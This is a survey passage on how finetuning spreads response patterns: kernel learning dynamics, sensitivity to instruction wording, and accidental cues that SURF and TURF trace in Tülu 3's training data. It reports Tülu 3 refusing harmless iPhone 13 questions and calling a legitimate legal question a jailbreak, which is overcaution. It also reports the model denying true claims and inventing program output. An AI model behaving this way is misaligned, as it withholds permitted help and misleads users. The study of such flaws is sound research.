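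Because probabilities sum to 1, $A$ subtracts the average score change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each output's score change. An equal increase in all the scores therefore has no effect.

Ren illustrates this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. After one training step on an image of a 4, the network gave "4" a higher probability on that image and on an image of a 9, which has a similar shape. Its prediction for an image of a 0 hardly changed.

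For a language model, the same calculation applies to each token. The change at token $m$ of some reply is a sum over the $L$ tokens of the training response:

$$\Delta_m \approx -\eta \sum_{l=1}^{L} A_m\, K_{m,l}\, G_l$$

The kernel $K_{m,l}$ compares the two texts at those positions, and each text includes the prompt and the reply so far. Two questions can therefore be very different while the ends of their replies are more alike. This might be why GSM8K's answer marker spreads further than the rest of its style, although Hewitt and colleagues did not measure the kernel.

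Ren and Sutherland use the decomposition to suggest why a finetuned model may answer one question with phrases or facts from its training response to another. As they finetuned models of up to about three billion parameters, the probability of answering a question with the response to a different training question kept rising. This may explain errors like the answer about the northern lights that Ghosh and colleagues traced to a training response. The result also shows that the kernel need not follow meaning, since two texts written by the same language model can be close by this measure even when their subjects are unrelated.

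### A toy calculation

An invented model with three weights makes the effect easy to calculate by hand. It chooses between two responses, code and prose, and represents each input by three features that are either 1 or 0: whether it contains a formal word such as "kindly", whether it asks for code, and whether it concerns an everyday topic. The probability of code is

$$p(\text{code} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot x}}$$

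where $w$ holds the weights, which all start at zero. Every input therefore starts at 0.50. A training step adds $\eta\,(t - p)\,x$ to the weights, with $t = 1$ for a code example and $t = 0$ for a prose example. In this model the kernel $K(x_o, x_u)$ is just $x_o \cdot x_u$, the number of features that the two inputs share.

Suppose the step size is 1 and the first example is "Kindly write a function that sorts a list", with code as the response. Its features are (1,1,0) and the error is 0.5, so the weights become (0.5, 0.5, 0). The same input now has a score of 1, which gives code a probability of 0.73. "Kindly suggest a dinner" has features (1,0,1). It shares only the formal word with the example, so its score is 0.5 and its probability of code rises to 0.62. "Suggest a dinner" has features (0,0,1). It shares no active features with the example, so its probability of code stays at 0.50.

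The model has begun to use "kindly" as a cue for code because a single example could not show which feature mattered. Suppose the next training example helps show this by contrast, pairing "Kindly suggest a dinner" with a prose response. The model gives code a probability of 0.62 there, so the step subtracts 0.62 from the weights of the formal word and the everyday topic. The weights become (−0.12, 0.5, −0.62).

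| Input | Features | Start | After the code example | After the contrast example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindly write a function | (1,1,0) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Write a function | (0,1,0) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Kindly suggest a dinner | (1,0,1) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Suggest a dinner | (0,0,1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The weight of the formal word "kindly" is now close to zero, while the weight of the request for code is unchanged. The contrast example lowered the weight of "kindly" because it contains that word. If the second example had been plain "Suggest a dinner" with a prose response, the weight would have stayed at 0.5. "Kindly suggest a dinner" would then have had a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.32, and "kindly" would still have made code more likely for any request.

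The same model can reproduce a leak if we add a fourth feature that is 1 for every input, just as chat template markers are present in every conversation. After training on the code example alone, this feature also has a weight of 0.5, and "Suggest a dinner" rises to 0.62, although it shares no word or topic with the example. A pattern that occurs in every training response can become attached to features that all inputs share, and no example in the GSM8K data would have corrected this for the hash marks.

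Narrow finetuning may improve replies to unrelated requests for a similar reason. In the three-feature version, training doesn't change the response to "Suggest a dinner" at all, but Hewitt and colleagues' mathematics-trained models did far better than their base models, so some of what they learned must have spread to nearly all requests. Whether it is writing a worked solution, a poem or a recipe, the model answers and then stops. Their hand-written adapter worked much less well without the rule that ended replies sooner, which suggests that stopping is an important part of the improvement.

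Explaining the chess games also requires the formula's sum over training examples. The total effect on an unrelated input is the sum of the products of $K$ and $G$ for each example. If nearly all the training responses begin with "1. e4", their corrections favour the same first token, and the sum can be large even when each kernel value is small. When the responses begin in many different ways, the corrections favour different first tokens, so no single token gains much. This would fit Hewitt and colleagues' guess about the openings, but it remains a guess until someone measures the kernel for such a model.

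### How far the linear picture holds

In the toy model the features are fixed, so the kernel never changes. In a real network the features come from pretraining and every update can change them, so two inputs that the model treated differently at the start may become more alike during finetuning. The decomposition also leaves out terms of order $\eta^2$. These matter in the toy calculation because the step is large, and the formula gives 0.82 for the trained input instead of the exact 0.73. Ren argues that these terms are negligible over one or a few steps with a small learning rate, but accepts that they can matter over a long training run. He also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers normally use optimisers such as Adam, which carry over part of each update to the next.

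His account allows the kernel to change during training, as long as the order of inputs by how much a training example affects them stays fairly stable. In the digit experiments, the size of the kernel changed a great deal during training, but the order of the digits remained relatively stable after an unsettled start.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language models behave this way on 14 language tasks. It found that finetuning often followed the predictions of a kernel when the prompt presented the task as filling in a missing word. The choice of prompt therefore affected both what the model learned and how well a linear theory described the learning.

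A more recent test compares a finetuned model directly with a linear copy of it. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, define the copy as

$$\bar f(x) = f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla f_{\theta_0}(x) \cdot (\bar\theta - \theta_0)$$

where $f_{\theta_0}$ is the pretrained model and $\bar\theta$ holds the copy's own parameters after training. Because the gradient is always that of the pretrained model, the copy has a constant kernel. They then added a penalty of strength $\lambda$ that keeps the finetuned parameters close to the pretrained ones, and measured the distance between the outputs of the two models.

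On a task that involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical, a penalty of 10 reduced the distance from 1.47 to 1.12 and barely changed accuracy, which went from 79.7% to 79.6%. A penalty of 50 reduced the distance only a little further, to 1.06, and accuracy dropped to 74.6%. On a task that involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the distance rose from 2.79 without a penalty to 3.40 with a weak penalty of 0.1, then fell to 2.30 with a penalty of 10. Finetuning is therefore not automatically linear, though a strong enough penalty brought it closer to linear in both tasks. The main experiments used low-rank updates to train RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters, to classify text, so they are weak evidence about a chat model that is hundreds of times larger and writes whole replies.

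*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025), a study of how to choose training data for a specialised field, gives more encouraging evidence for language models. It reports that the kernel changes during finetuning but its direction stays nearly the same. The cosine similarity between the kernels before and during training, treated as two long lists of numbers, can exceed 0.99. The study concludes that the kernel at the start is a reliable guide to which examples will be useful throughout training. This fits Ren's assumption that relative influence is stable, but it doesn't settle the matter for individual pairs of inputs. The largest entries dominate a cosine, so a few small entries, including those an accidental cue may depend on, could change a lot without lowering it much.

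The amount of computation is a further obstacle in large models. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $K$ has ten billion entries for a single pair of token positions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the decomposition to models that refuse harmless requests, therefore considers only the first token of the reply and approximates the calculation. Using only the first token is sensible for refusals, which are often recognisable within a few words, but it would miss a pattern such as GSM8K's hash marks, which appear only at the end.

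One could test the kernel account directly by computing a model's kernel between the GSM8K training problems and a range of other requests at the start of finetuning, then checking whether it predicts which replies later take on the GSM8K style. Hewitt and colleagues' plot comes close to this test, but they measured similarity with a separate embedding model, which may group requests differently from the model they finetuned.

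## How the wording of an instruction changes the answer

An instruction's wording can change while the task and the input stay the same. If finetuning ties response patterns to features of the text, as the kernel account suggests, a model should do better with wording from its training data than with new wording.

### Accuracy with observed and unobserved instructions

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested this on the Flan-T5, Alpaca and T0 families of finetuned models. They had 36 graduate students in language processing write 319 instructions that they would use for tasks in two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and BIG-bench Lite is a small selection of varied tasks, of which the comparison used 14. The researchers took the observed instructions from each family's finetuning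 data, choosing phrasings general enough to fit any task of a given type, such as "Pick one category for the following text." They counted the permitted option that the model scored highest as its answer, so badly formatted replies can't explain the losses.

| Model | Observed | Unobserved | Overall loss | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | 57.3% | 54.2% | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 61.4% | 59.2% | 2.2 | 0.5 |
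| T0++ 11B | 52.6% | 49.8% | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| Alpaca-7B | 44.1% | 38.5% | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| Alpaca-13B | 49.1% | 43.9% | 5.2 | 0.9 |

Sun and colleagues write that the average loss is over five points, but the losses in their results table average 3.8 and vary widely. The largest is Alpaca-7B's loss of 15.7 points on tasks with several answer categories. This group contains only two datasets, and the whole loss comes from one of them, a fact-checking task called VitaminC, where accuracy fell from 51.4% to 18.1%. The overall score weights the four groups of tasks equally, so VitaminC alone accounts for about four points of each Alpaca model's overall loss.

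New wordings also made accuracy less predictable. On a task about describing code, Flan-T5-11B averaged 83.6% with observed instructions, and the standard deviation between wordings was 1.7 points. With the students' instructions, the average was 72.9% and the standard deviation was 22.2 points, so some worked well and others very badly. The gap between observed and unobserved instructions did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

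The two sets of instructions differ in more than whether the model had trained on them. The observed ones are general templates from published datasets, while students wrote the others for particular tasks, and some of the students' instructions may be less clear. Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, kept the input sentences fixed and varied the form of the task. They asked six models how two names in a sentence are related, using either multiple-choice questions, which were a familiar form, or relation extraction, which was not among the models' finetuning tasks. Scores were lower for relation extraction in 18 of 24 comparisons. On one dataset, Flan-T5-11B scored 66.8 on multiple choice and 49.8 on relation extraction. But the multiple-choice version also spells out each relation as a full sentence, which could make it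 easier for a model regardless of its training.

### Distance from the nearest observed instruction

Sun and colleagues thought the losses on MMLU might be small because its unobserved instructions were closer to the observed ones. All MMLU tasks have the same format, so the students wrote general question-answering instructions for it. To test this explanation, the researchers took the model's internal activations just before it chose its first answer token, and measured the straight-line distance between those for each unobserved instruction and those for the nearest observed one. These distances come from the finetuned model itself, unlike the embeddings in Hewitt and colleagues' plot.

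For Flan-T5-11B, accuracy fell more on groups of tasks with a larger average distance. The average distance was 19.8 for MMLU, where accuracy fell by 0.5 points, and 37.9 for the question-answering tasks in BIG-bench Lite, where it fell by 3.4 points. The two groups of classification tasks fell between these on both measures. But four averages are limited evidence, and a regression of accuracy loss on distance showed only a weak relationship (p = 0.08).

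Sun and colleagues then tried to make the model treat equivalent instructions alike. GPT-4 paraphrased the instructions of about 1,000 training examples, and the researchers put a soft prompt, a short series of trainable vectors, in front of each input. They froze the model's own weights and trained only the soft prompt, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + 0.8\, L_{\text{KL}}$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual finetuning loss. $L_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the model's token probabilities under a paraphrase differ from those under the original instruction.

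Training a soft prompt on paraphrased instructions, with a penalty for giving different answers to equivalent instructions, raised Alpaca-7B's accuracy on BIG-bench Lite from 42.9% to 46.6% with instructions it hadn't seen in training. The gap between seen and unseen instructions narrowed from 4.7 points to 1.3 for Alpaca-7B, and from 4.2 points to 2.2 for Flan-T5-3B. Without the penalty, the soft prompt made almost no difference. Finetuning all the weights on the same paraphrases lowered accuracy in both models, so showing the models more wordings wasn't enough.

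### An observed instruction for the wrong task

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues gave Flan-T5-11B six kinds of instruction on seven BIG-bench datasets. One kind was taken from the finetuning data but written for a completely different task with the same type of answer. They still scored the replies against the correct answers to the actual task.

| Instruction | In the finetuning data? | Accuracy |
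|---|---|---|
| From the most similar training task | Yes | 60.5% |
| From a different task with the same answer type | Yes | 57.4% |
| Written by the students | No | 56.8% |
| Written by the task's designer | No | 56.4% |
| Random and irrelevant | No | 39.3% |
| From the most similar task, but negated | Altered | 30.0% |

The difference is too small to support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that an incorrect instruction seen in training outperforms a correct one that was not. The incorrect instruction beat the students' instructions by 0.6 points, while accuracy varied by about two points between wordings of the same kind. Its lead over the designers' instructions depends on one dataset, conceptual combinations, where it scored 78.9% and the designer's instruction scored 58.3%. On the other six datasets, the designers' instructions did better on average.

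Surprisingly, the model did about as well with the wrong instruction as with the right one. The question and its answer options often make the task clear, so the model may need the instruction mainly to know what type of answer to give. But the instruction's content still affected the model's answers. Negating a familiar instruction halved its accuracy, to well below its score with an irrelevant instruction.

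### Learning the output format

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested what a model learns from instructions during finetuning by removing most of the instructions' content. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. Each prompt normally contained a definition of the task and one or two worked examples. In the simplified version, they reduced the definition of each classification task to a list of permitted labels and deleted the definitions of most other tasks.

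Models trained and tested with the simplified definitions did almost as well as models given the full ones. The same held for LLaMA-7B, which scored 56.6% on classification with simplified definitions and 59.2% with full ones. However, the prompts still contained correct worked examples, from which a model could often infer the task.

In a second experiment, Kung and Peng kept the definitions but gave the models wrong worked examples during training. Each example had the right kind of input and output but an incorrect answer. With up to 50 training items per task, these models matched those trained with correct examples, and with 200 they fell slightly behind. In the test prompts, however, wrong examples lowered every model's scores. A finetuned model therefore uses the examples in its prompt, even if correct examples contributed little to its training.

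Much of the improvement from finetuning came from learning the answer format. Training on one item per task raised the share of classification answers that were permitted labels from 27% to 97%, and raised accuracy from 12.8% to 43%. Picking a permitted label at random scores 42.6%. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the additional training taught the model something beyond the format.

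Format errors can also distort comparisons between models. On the same test, T0 scored 34.0% on classification, below random guessing, because only 65% of its answers were permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted its output to those labels, it scored 51.3%, higher than the model they had trained.

These results complement the response-tuning experiments of Hewitt and colleagues and of An and colleagues, in which models learned to answer requests without seeing any during finetuning. In both cases, the models may already have learned to use instructions during pretraining. Kung and Peng acknowledge this possibility. They tested no model above seven billion parameters and none trained with RLHF. One exception to their results was Alpaca-7B, which its developers had finetuned on varied requests and not on this task collection. Simplifying the definitions in its test prompts lowered its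 score by 3.4 points on classification and by 9.6 points on tasks that call for written text. The definition seems to matter much more when an answer has no fixed set of labels.

### The POSIX sensitivity index

Accuracy is a poor measure of sensitivity to wording because a model scores zero whether it gives the same wrong answer to every phrasing or a different wrong answer to each. In *POSIX*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed an index that doesn't use the correct answer.

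Take $N$ prompts $x_1$ to $x_N$ with the same intent, and let $y_j$ be the model's response to $x_j$, with a length of $L_j$ tokens. For any two different prompts $x_i$ and $x_j$, define

$$d_{ij} = \frac{\left|\log p(y_j \mid x_i) - \log p(y_j \mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}$$

The quantity $d_{ij}$ measures how much the probability of the response to $x_j$ changes when another wording, $x_i$, replaces the original prompt. Dividing by the response's length makes short and long responses comparable. The sensitivity for a set of prompts is the mean of $d_{ij}$ over all ordered pairs, and POSIX is the average of these sensitivities over all the sets. POSIX is zero if wording makes no difference, and a value of 0.69 means that a change of wording typically doubles or halves the probability per token.

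Chatterjee and colleagues created 60 variants of each prompt, divided equally between spelling errors, changes of template and paraphrases, and compared four base models with their finetuned versions. For paraphrases of open-ended requests from the Alpaca dataset, all four finetuned versions were more sensitive:

| Model family | Base model | Finetuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.25 | 0.66 |
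| Llama-3-8B | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.28 | 0.63 |

For changes of template on MMLU, three of the four finetuned versions were less sensitive than their base models, and Mistral was the exception.

Most finetuned versions had gone through both instruction finetuning and preference training. To separate the two, the researchers finetuned the Llama-2 and Mistral base models on FLAN, an instruction dataset with many multiple-choice questions and templates. Llama-2's sensitivity to MMLU templates fell from 1.12 to 0.23, compared with 0.81 for the released chat model. Its sensitivity to paraphrases of open-ended requests barely changed, from 0.25 to 0.27. Instruction finetuning can therefore make a model much less sensitive to the kinds of variation in its training data. The chat model's greater sensitivity to paraphrases must have come from something else in its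 training, possibly preference training or a different instruction dataset.

POSIX may also exaggerate the effect of finetuning. Jang and colleagues found that finetuned models concentrate their probability on fewer answers. If a model assigns a very high probability to a response under one wording, even a modest shift towards another response can produce a large log ratio. A higher POSIX value therefore may not mean more answers are wrong.

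Adding one worked example to the prompt usually reduced sensitivity to wording. For paraphrased MMLU questions, it lowered the Llama-2 base model's sensitivity index from 0.16 to 0.04, and further examples added little. Sun and colleagues also found that one example slightly narrowed the gap between observed and unobserved instructions. But larger models were not reliably more stable; OLMo-7B was more sensitive than OLMo-1B on MMLU.

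### Sensitivity before and after finetuning in newer models

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, studied five models that had already gone through instruction finetuning: Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the older Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Choi finetuned them further to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using the same instruction in every training example, and then tested them with ten paraphrases of it not seen in training.

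The score is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model ranks its top ten passages. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of this score over the ten paraphrases. Choi trained each model three times with a short instruction and, separately, three times with a longer one that defined relevance in detail.

| Model | Before | After training with the short instruction | After training with the detailed instruction |
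|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

Before finetuning, the smallest model's score ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on how the instruction was paraphrased. Finetuning with one fixed instruction more than halved the two smaller Qwen3 models' sensitivity to wording. The benefit carried over to new phrasings, although training on only one could have made the models depend on it.

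In the 8-billion-parameter model, neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two training instructions is (0.010, 95% interval 0.002 to 0.017). A third training instruction, also more detailed than the short one, gave nearly the same difference. Gemma showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which could be chance, and Mistral showed none. The detailed instruction still raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 0.710 to 0.729, so a developer who tested only the average would miss the difference in stability. Choi does not identify the cause, and the training instructions differ in both length and strictness.

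A second experiment, on product searches, provides a cleaner comparison of observed and unobserved wordings than Sun and colleagues' study. Choi trained copies of Qwen3-8B with one of two instructions and tested every copy with both. Each instruction was therefore observed for some copies and unobserved for others, so the results can't be explained by one instruction being clearer. The first instruction gave 70.3% accuracy in the copies trained with it and 68.8% in the others. For the second, the figures were 69.6% and 68.3%. On average, accuracy was about 1.4 points higher with an observed wording. The advantage was about one point when Choi compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels instead of having the model write its answer. These differences are small and come from three training runs each.

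The scoring method had a greater effect on the conclusion about sensitivity. With written answers, sensitivity rose after finetuning, from 0.012 to 0.014 with one training instruction and 0.017 with the other. With label probabilities, it started at 0.014 and either fell to 0.012 or stayed the same. Invalid answers don't explain the difference, since 99.8% of the written answers were valid labels. Sensitivity figures from studies with different scoring methods therefore aren't directly comparable.

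### Instructions that conflict with a familiar task

A paraphrased instruction still calls for the usual answer, but other changes in wording can call for a different one, such as a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. A model that relies on the familiar form of the task may then give the usual answer anyway. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested this in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* by asking instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models to choose an incorrect option, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They phrased each request in three ways.

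A model can avoid the usual answer simply because it doesn't know it. Farajidizaji and Raina therefore count only the questions that a model answers correctly under a normal instruction. The failure rate is the share of these on which it gives the same correct answer despite the request for a different one:

$$\text{failure rate} = P(\hat y_{\text{conflict}} = y \mid \hat y_{\text{normal}} = y)$$

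Here $y$ is the correct answer, and each $\hat y$ is the model's answer under one of the two instructions. The table shows one of the three datasets for each task.

| Parameters | Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | Film review sentiment (Rotten Tomatoes) | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 79.8% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 92.1% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 36.1% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
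| 9 billion | 20.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 0.5% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The smallest models mostly gave the usual answer and the largest mostly complied, but compliance did not rise steadily with model size. On MultiArith, the largest model failed more often than the 9-billion-parameter one. The first two arithmetic figures are uncertain because those models solved fewer than 10% of the 180 problems under the normal instruction.

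The performance of medium-sized models depended heavily on how the request was phrased. When the 9-billion-parameter model was asked to reverse the sentiment of financial news, its failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three phrasings. With a spread that large, the model must have almost always followed the instruction under at least one phrasing and almost never under another.

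Farajidizaji and Raina don't show why the models fail. Instruction finetuning could be responsible, since it normally rewards correct answers, but pretraining text also pairs questions with correct answers far more often than with deliberately wrong ones. Testing the base models would help separate these explanations. The researchers also made compliance harder than it might be in ordinary use by turning off the models' step-by-step reasoning mode and asking for the answer alone, so a model had to find the correct answer and alter it before writing anything. A small model may have recognised the request but been unable to carry it out under those conditions.

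### Frontier models

None of the models in these experiments is close to the frontier. The largest has 27 billion parameters, and Sun and colleagues say their findings may not extend to much larger models. The Qwen results suggest that both problems shrink as models grow, since sensitivity to paraphrases fell sharply between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and failures on conflicting instructions fell between 0.8 and 27 billion. But each trend comes from one model family, and larger Flan-T5 and OLMo models were not reliably more stable than smaller ones.

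Farajidizaji and Raina report that Murthy and colleagues (2025) found that even large instruction-tuned models can fail to follow simple instructions to modify an answer. They also report that Fu and colleagues (2026) found that stronger mathematical reasoning does not necessarily make a model better at meeting a user's other requirements. Neither result shows how often today's strongest models fail, or whether instruction finetuning is the cause.

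Some of these methods are easier to apply to closed models than others. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can compare its accuracy across paraphrases or give it conflicting instructions. POSIX also requires the probability that the model assigns to a chosen response, which a provider may not make available. Comparing observed and unobserved instructions requires the finetuning data. Without that data, an outsider could find that a closed model is sensitive to wording but could not tell whether the wordings that work best are the ones it was trained on.

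## Accidental cues in mixed training data

Tülu 3 is one of the few finished models whose finetuning data outsiders can check. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built it on Llama 3.1 and published all its post-training data, including about 940,000 SFT examples. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced some of the model's odd habits to this data. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes writes code that nobody asked for when a request contains formal words such as "elucidate". That word occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

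Murray and colleagues argue that such habits result from how developers assemble post-training data. Developers combine many datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach the model something different, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. The examples in a chunk often also share features such as vocabulary, layout or a way of asking questions, and these may be rare in the rest of the data. The model can then learn a shared feature as a cue for the behaviour that the chunk teaches.

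*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar problem in causal terms. A curator who selects examples of a task may also select a trait, such as a persona, that all the examples share, and the two then can't be separated using the data alone. Murray and colleagues add that training data shows when a behaviour should occur but rarely where it should stop.

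### How SURF searches for failures

SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) is Murray and colleagues' tool for finding prompts on which a model shows a behaviour where it is inappropriate. It needs only the model's replies, so it also works on closed models. The person running SURF first writes a rubric that describes the failure, such as the model telling users they are wrong when they are right.

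The search combines attributes, which are short descriptions of a prompt, such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues took the attributes from the prompts in Tülu 3's SFT data. SURF draws up to five attributes at random, and a language model writes a prompt that fits all of them. A typical round produces 360 prompts, which SURF sends to the model under test. A judge model then scores each reply against the rubric from 0 to 100, where scores above 70 indicate clear failures. One reply scored 91 for dismissing a question about Article 33 of China's Veterans' Law as a "fabricated jailbreak attempt".

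SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far in a buffer $\mathcal{B}$ and uses them to choose attributes for the next round. The weight of an attribute $a$ is

$$w(a) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}} s_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

where $s_j$ is the score of prompt $j$ and $A_j$ is the set of attributes behind it. Suppose the buffer holds three prompts. The first scored 90 and combines formal vocabulary with a question about a word, the second scored 60 and combines formal vocabulary with Russian, and the third scored 30 and is about cars. Formal vocabulary gets a weight of 150 out of a total of 330, so the next round draws it about 45% of the time.

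Later rounds therefore concentrate on attributes that have already produced failures. Scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds. Separate searches converge on different kinds of prompts, so Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel.

### How TURF traces a failure to the data

TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) starts from a failed reply and looks for a feature of the prompt that could have caused it. The method requires access to the training data. Before any tracing, a language model writes ten attributes for every training prompt and ten for every training response. A clustering algorithm then sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 groups by their embeddings, so that similar attributes such as "informal tone" and "casual register" end up together.

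Murray and colleagues illustrate the tracing with a request to explain mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer and without code. The model gives a long answer full of code. One judge model lists ten attributes of this reply without seeing the rubric, because a judge that sees the rubric tends to repeat it ("didn't follow instructions"). A second judge, which sees the rubric, picks the three attributes most responsible for the failure. Murray and colleagues call each one a crux.

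For each crux, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data and counts how often each group of prompt attributes occurs in the corresponding prompts. In the mergesort example, "mentions a programming concept" has 847 hits, "mentions Python" has 312 and "is in Korean" has 3. The trigger is the attribute of the failed prompt whose group has the most hits.

A feature's count reflects how common the feature is among examples of the behaviour, $P(\text{feature} \mid \text{behaviour})$. Predicting the behaviour from the feature requires the reverse, $P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{feature})$. A feature found in most prompts would have a high count without predicting anything. A high count therefore doesn't prove that the model uses the feature as a cue, and TURF's results are hypotheses that need a further test.

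### Cases from the Tülu 3 data

TURF gave formal and elaborate vocabulary as the trigger for the unrequested code, with 831 hits out of 1,000. The concentration of "elucidate" in one coding dataset supports this, since it means the word predicts code in the training data.

Tülu 3 also sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models. Only 220 training prompts, about one in 4,300 SFT examples, teach the model who made it, and TURF linked the false claims to those prompts with 212 hits. Missing knowledge may not explain the claims, at least for Claude, because, as Murray and colleagues point out, Anthropic announced Claude in March 2023, nine months before Llama 3.1's knowledge cutoff.

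Tülu 3 uses SymPy, a Python package for algebra, more often when a question contains LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. This habit affects its benchmark scores. LaTeX appears in 23% of the prompts in NuminaMath, one of the model's mathematics training datasets, but in only 0.07% of those in the others, and 65% of NuminaMath's responses use SymPy. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these responses it may invent the program's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to questions from another mathematics dataset without changing their meaning, the model's use of SymPy rose by 50% and its accuracy fell, because the invented results were often wrong.

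The other habit comes from data extraction tasks, whose prompts contain phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:" and ask for very short answers. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logical reasoning questions in this style without asking for a short answer. Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no reasoning shown, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, answered the same questions with little change in length or accuracy, so the new style probably didn't make the questions themselves harder.

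Some links are much narrower. Several training examples contain refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and Tülu 3 refuses to answer a range of harmless questions about it, even though the phone had been on sale for two years by Llama 3.1's cutoff. Other examples are bad data. In one, a parent asks how to encourage a child to read, and the response is a short story about a boy named Alex. Tülu 3 answers simple questions of this kind in a literary style about 8% of the time.

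A topic's share of the training data is a poor guide to its effect. *Watch the Weights* (2025) examined the directions in which finetuning had changed the weights of an OLMo model. Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7% of the data but accounted for none of the directions found, while content about the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% and accounted for three. The shares come from samples of 3,000 examples, so the Midjourney figure represents only three or four examples per sample.

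### Evidence from other methods

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found another of Tülu 3's accidental links by starting from the data instead of a failed reply. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into features, many of which people can label. Jiang and colleagues counted how often features of prompts and responses occurred together in 10,000 SFT examples. Features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompt occurred together with a feature for "hope" in the response, because many solutions to mathematics problems ended with "I hope it is correct". Tülu 3's developers had instructed the model that wrote the data to include this phrase.

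Jiang and colleagues then tested new prompts. Tülu 3 used the phrase on problems with several parts and a character, including some coding problems. Meta's finetuned Llama 3.1 model, which has the same base, never used it. Murray and colleagues found the same pattern with their own tools. More than 100,000 training examples contain the phrase, and it follows 93% of the prompts with numbered parts.

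Grammar can also become a cue. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (*Learning the Wrong Lessons*, 2025) finetuned OLMo 2 models on 21,606 artificial examples that paired each subject area with its own sequence of parts of speech. They then tested the models on facts phrased in the sequence paired with their subject and in one paired with another subject.

| Model size | Familiar pattern | Familiar pattern, opposite meaning | Another subject's pattern |
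|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.40 |

The models gave the trained answer almost as often when key words were replaced by their antonyms, so the sentence pattern seems to have mattered more than the meaning. They gave it much less often when random words filled the same pattern, with scores of 0.13 to 0.24. The experiment was controlled, but its training data linked grammar to subject much more strictly than ordinary data would.

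Shaib and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 7B on instructions from its real finetuning data. For sentiment classification, accuracy with synonyms was 0.85 for patterns in the model's "domain" and 0.48 for the others. However, they defined the domain as the patterns with which the model had already answered correctly, so some of the gap would appear even if the model had learned no link between grammar and subject.

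### Removing examples and adding contrast examples

The Tülu 3 cases so far compare a pattern in the data with a behavior of the finished model. To test whether the data causes the behavior, Murray and colleagues changed the data and finetuned again, starting with the phrase "I hope it is correct". When none of the SFT examples contained the phrase, the model never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. When the researchers mixed examples containing the phrase with copies that had it removed, how often the model used it varied with the mixture.

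The main test examined a more harmful habit in Tülu 3, whose training data includes CoCoNot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against the user. About 250 of them ask about inventions that never happened, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the response denies the claim. Tülu 3 learned to deny true claims in the same format. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not invent it.

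Murray and colleagues varied the number of these denials in the training data and, separately, the number of contrast examples, which paired questions about real inventions in the same format with correct answers. Removing denials or adding contrast examples made the model reject fewer true claims. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so the model kept the behaviour that the developers wanted. The contrast examples work like the second example in the toy calculation, which contained the word "kindly" without code.

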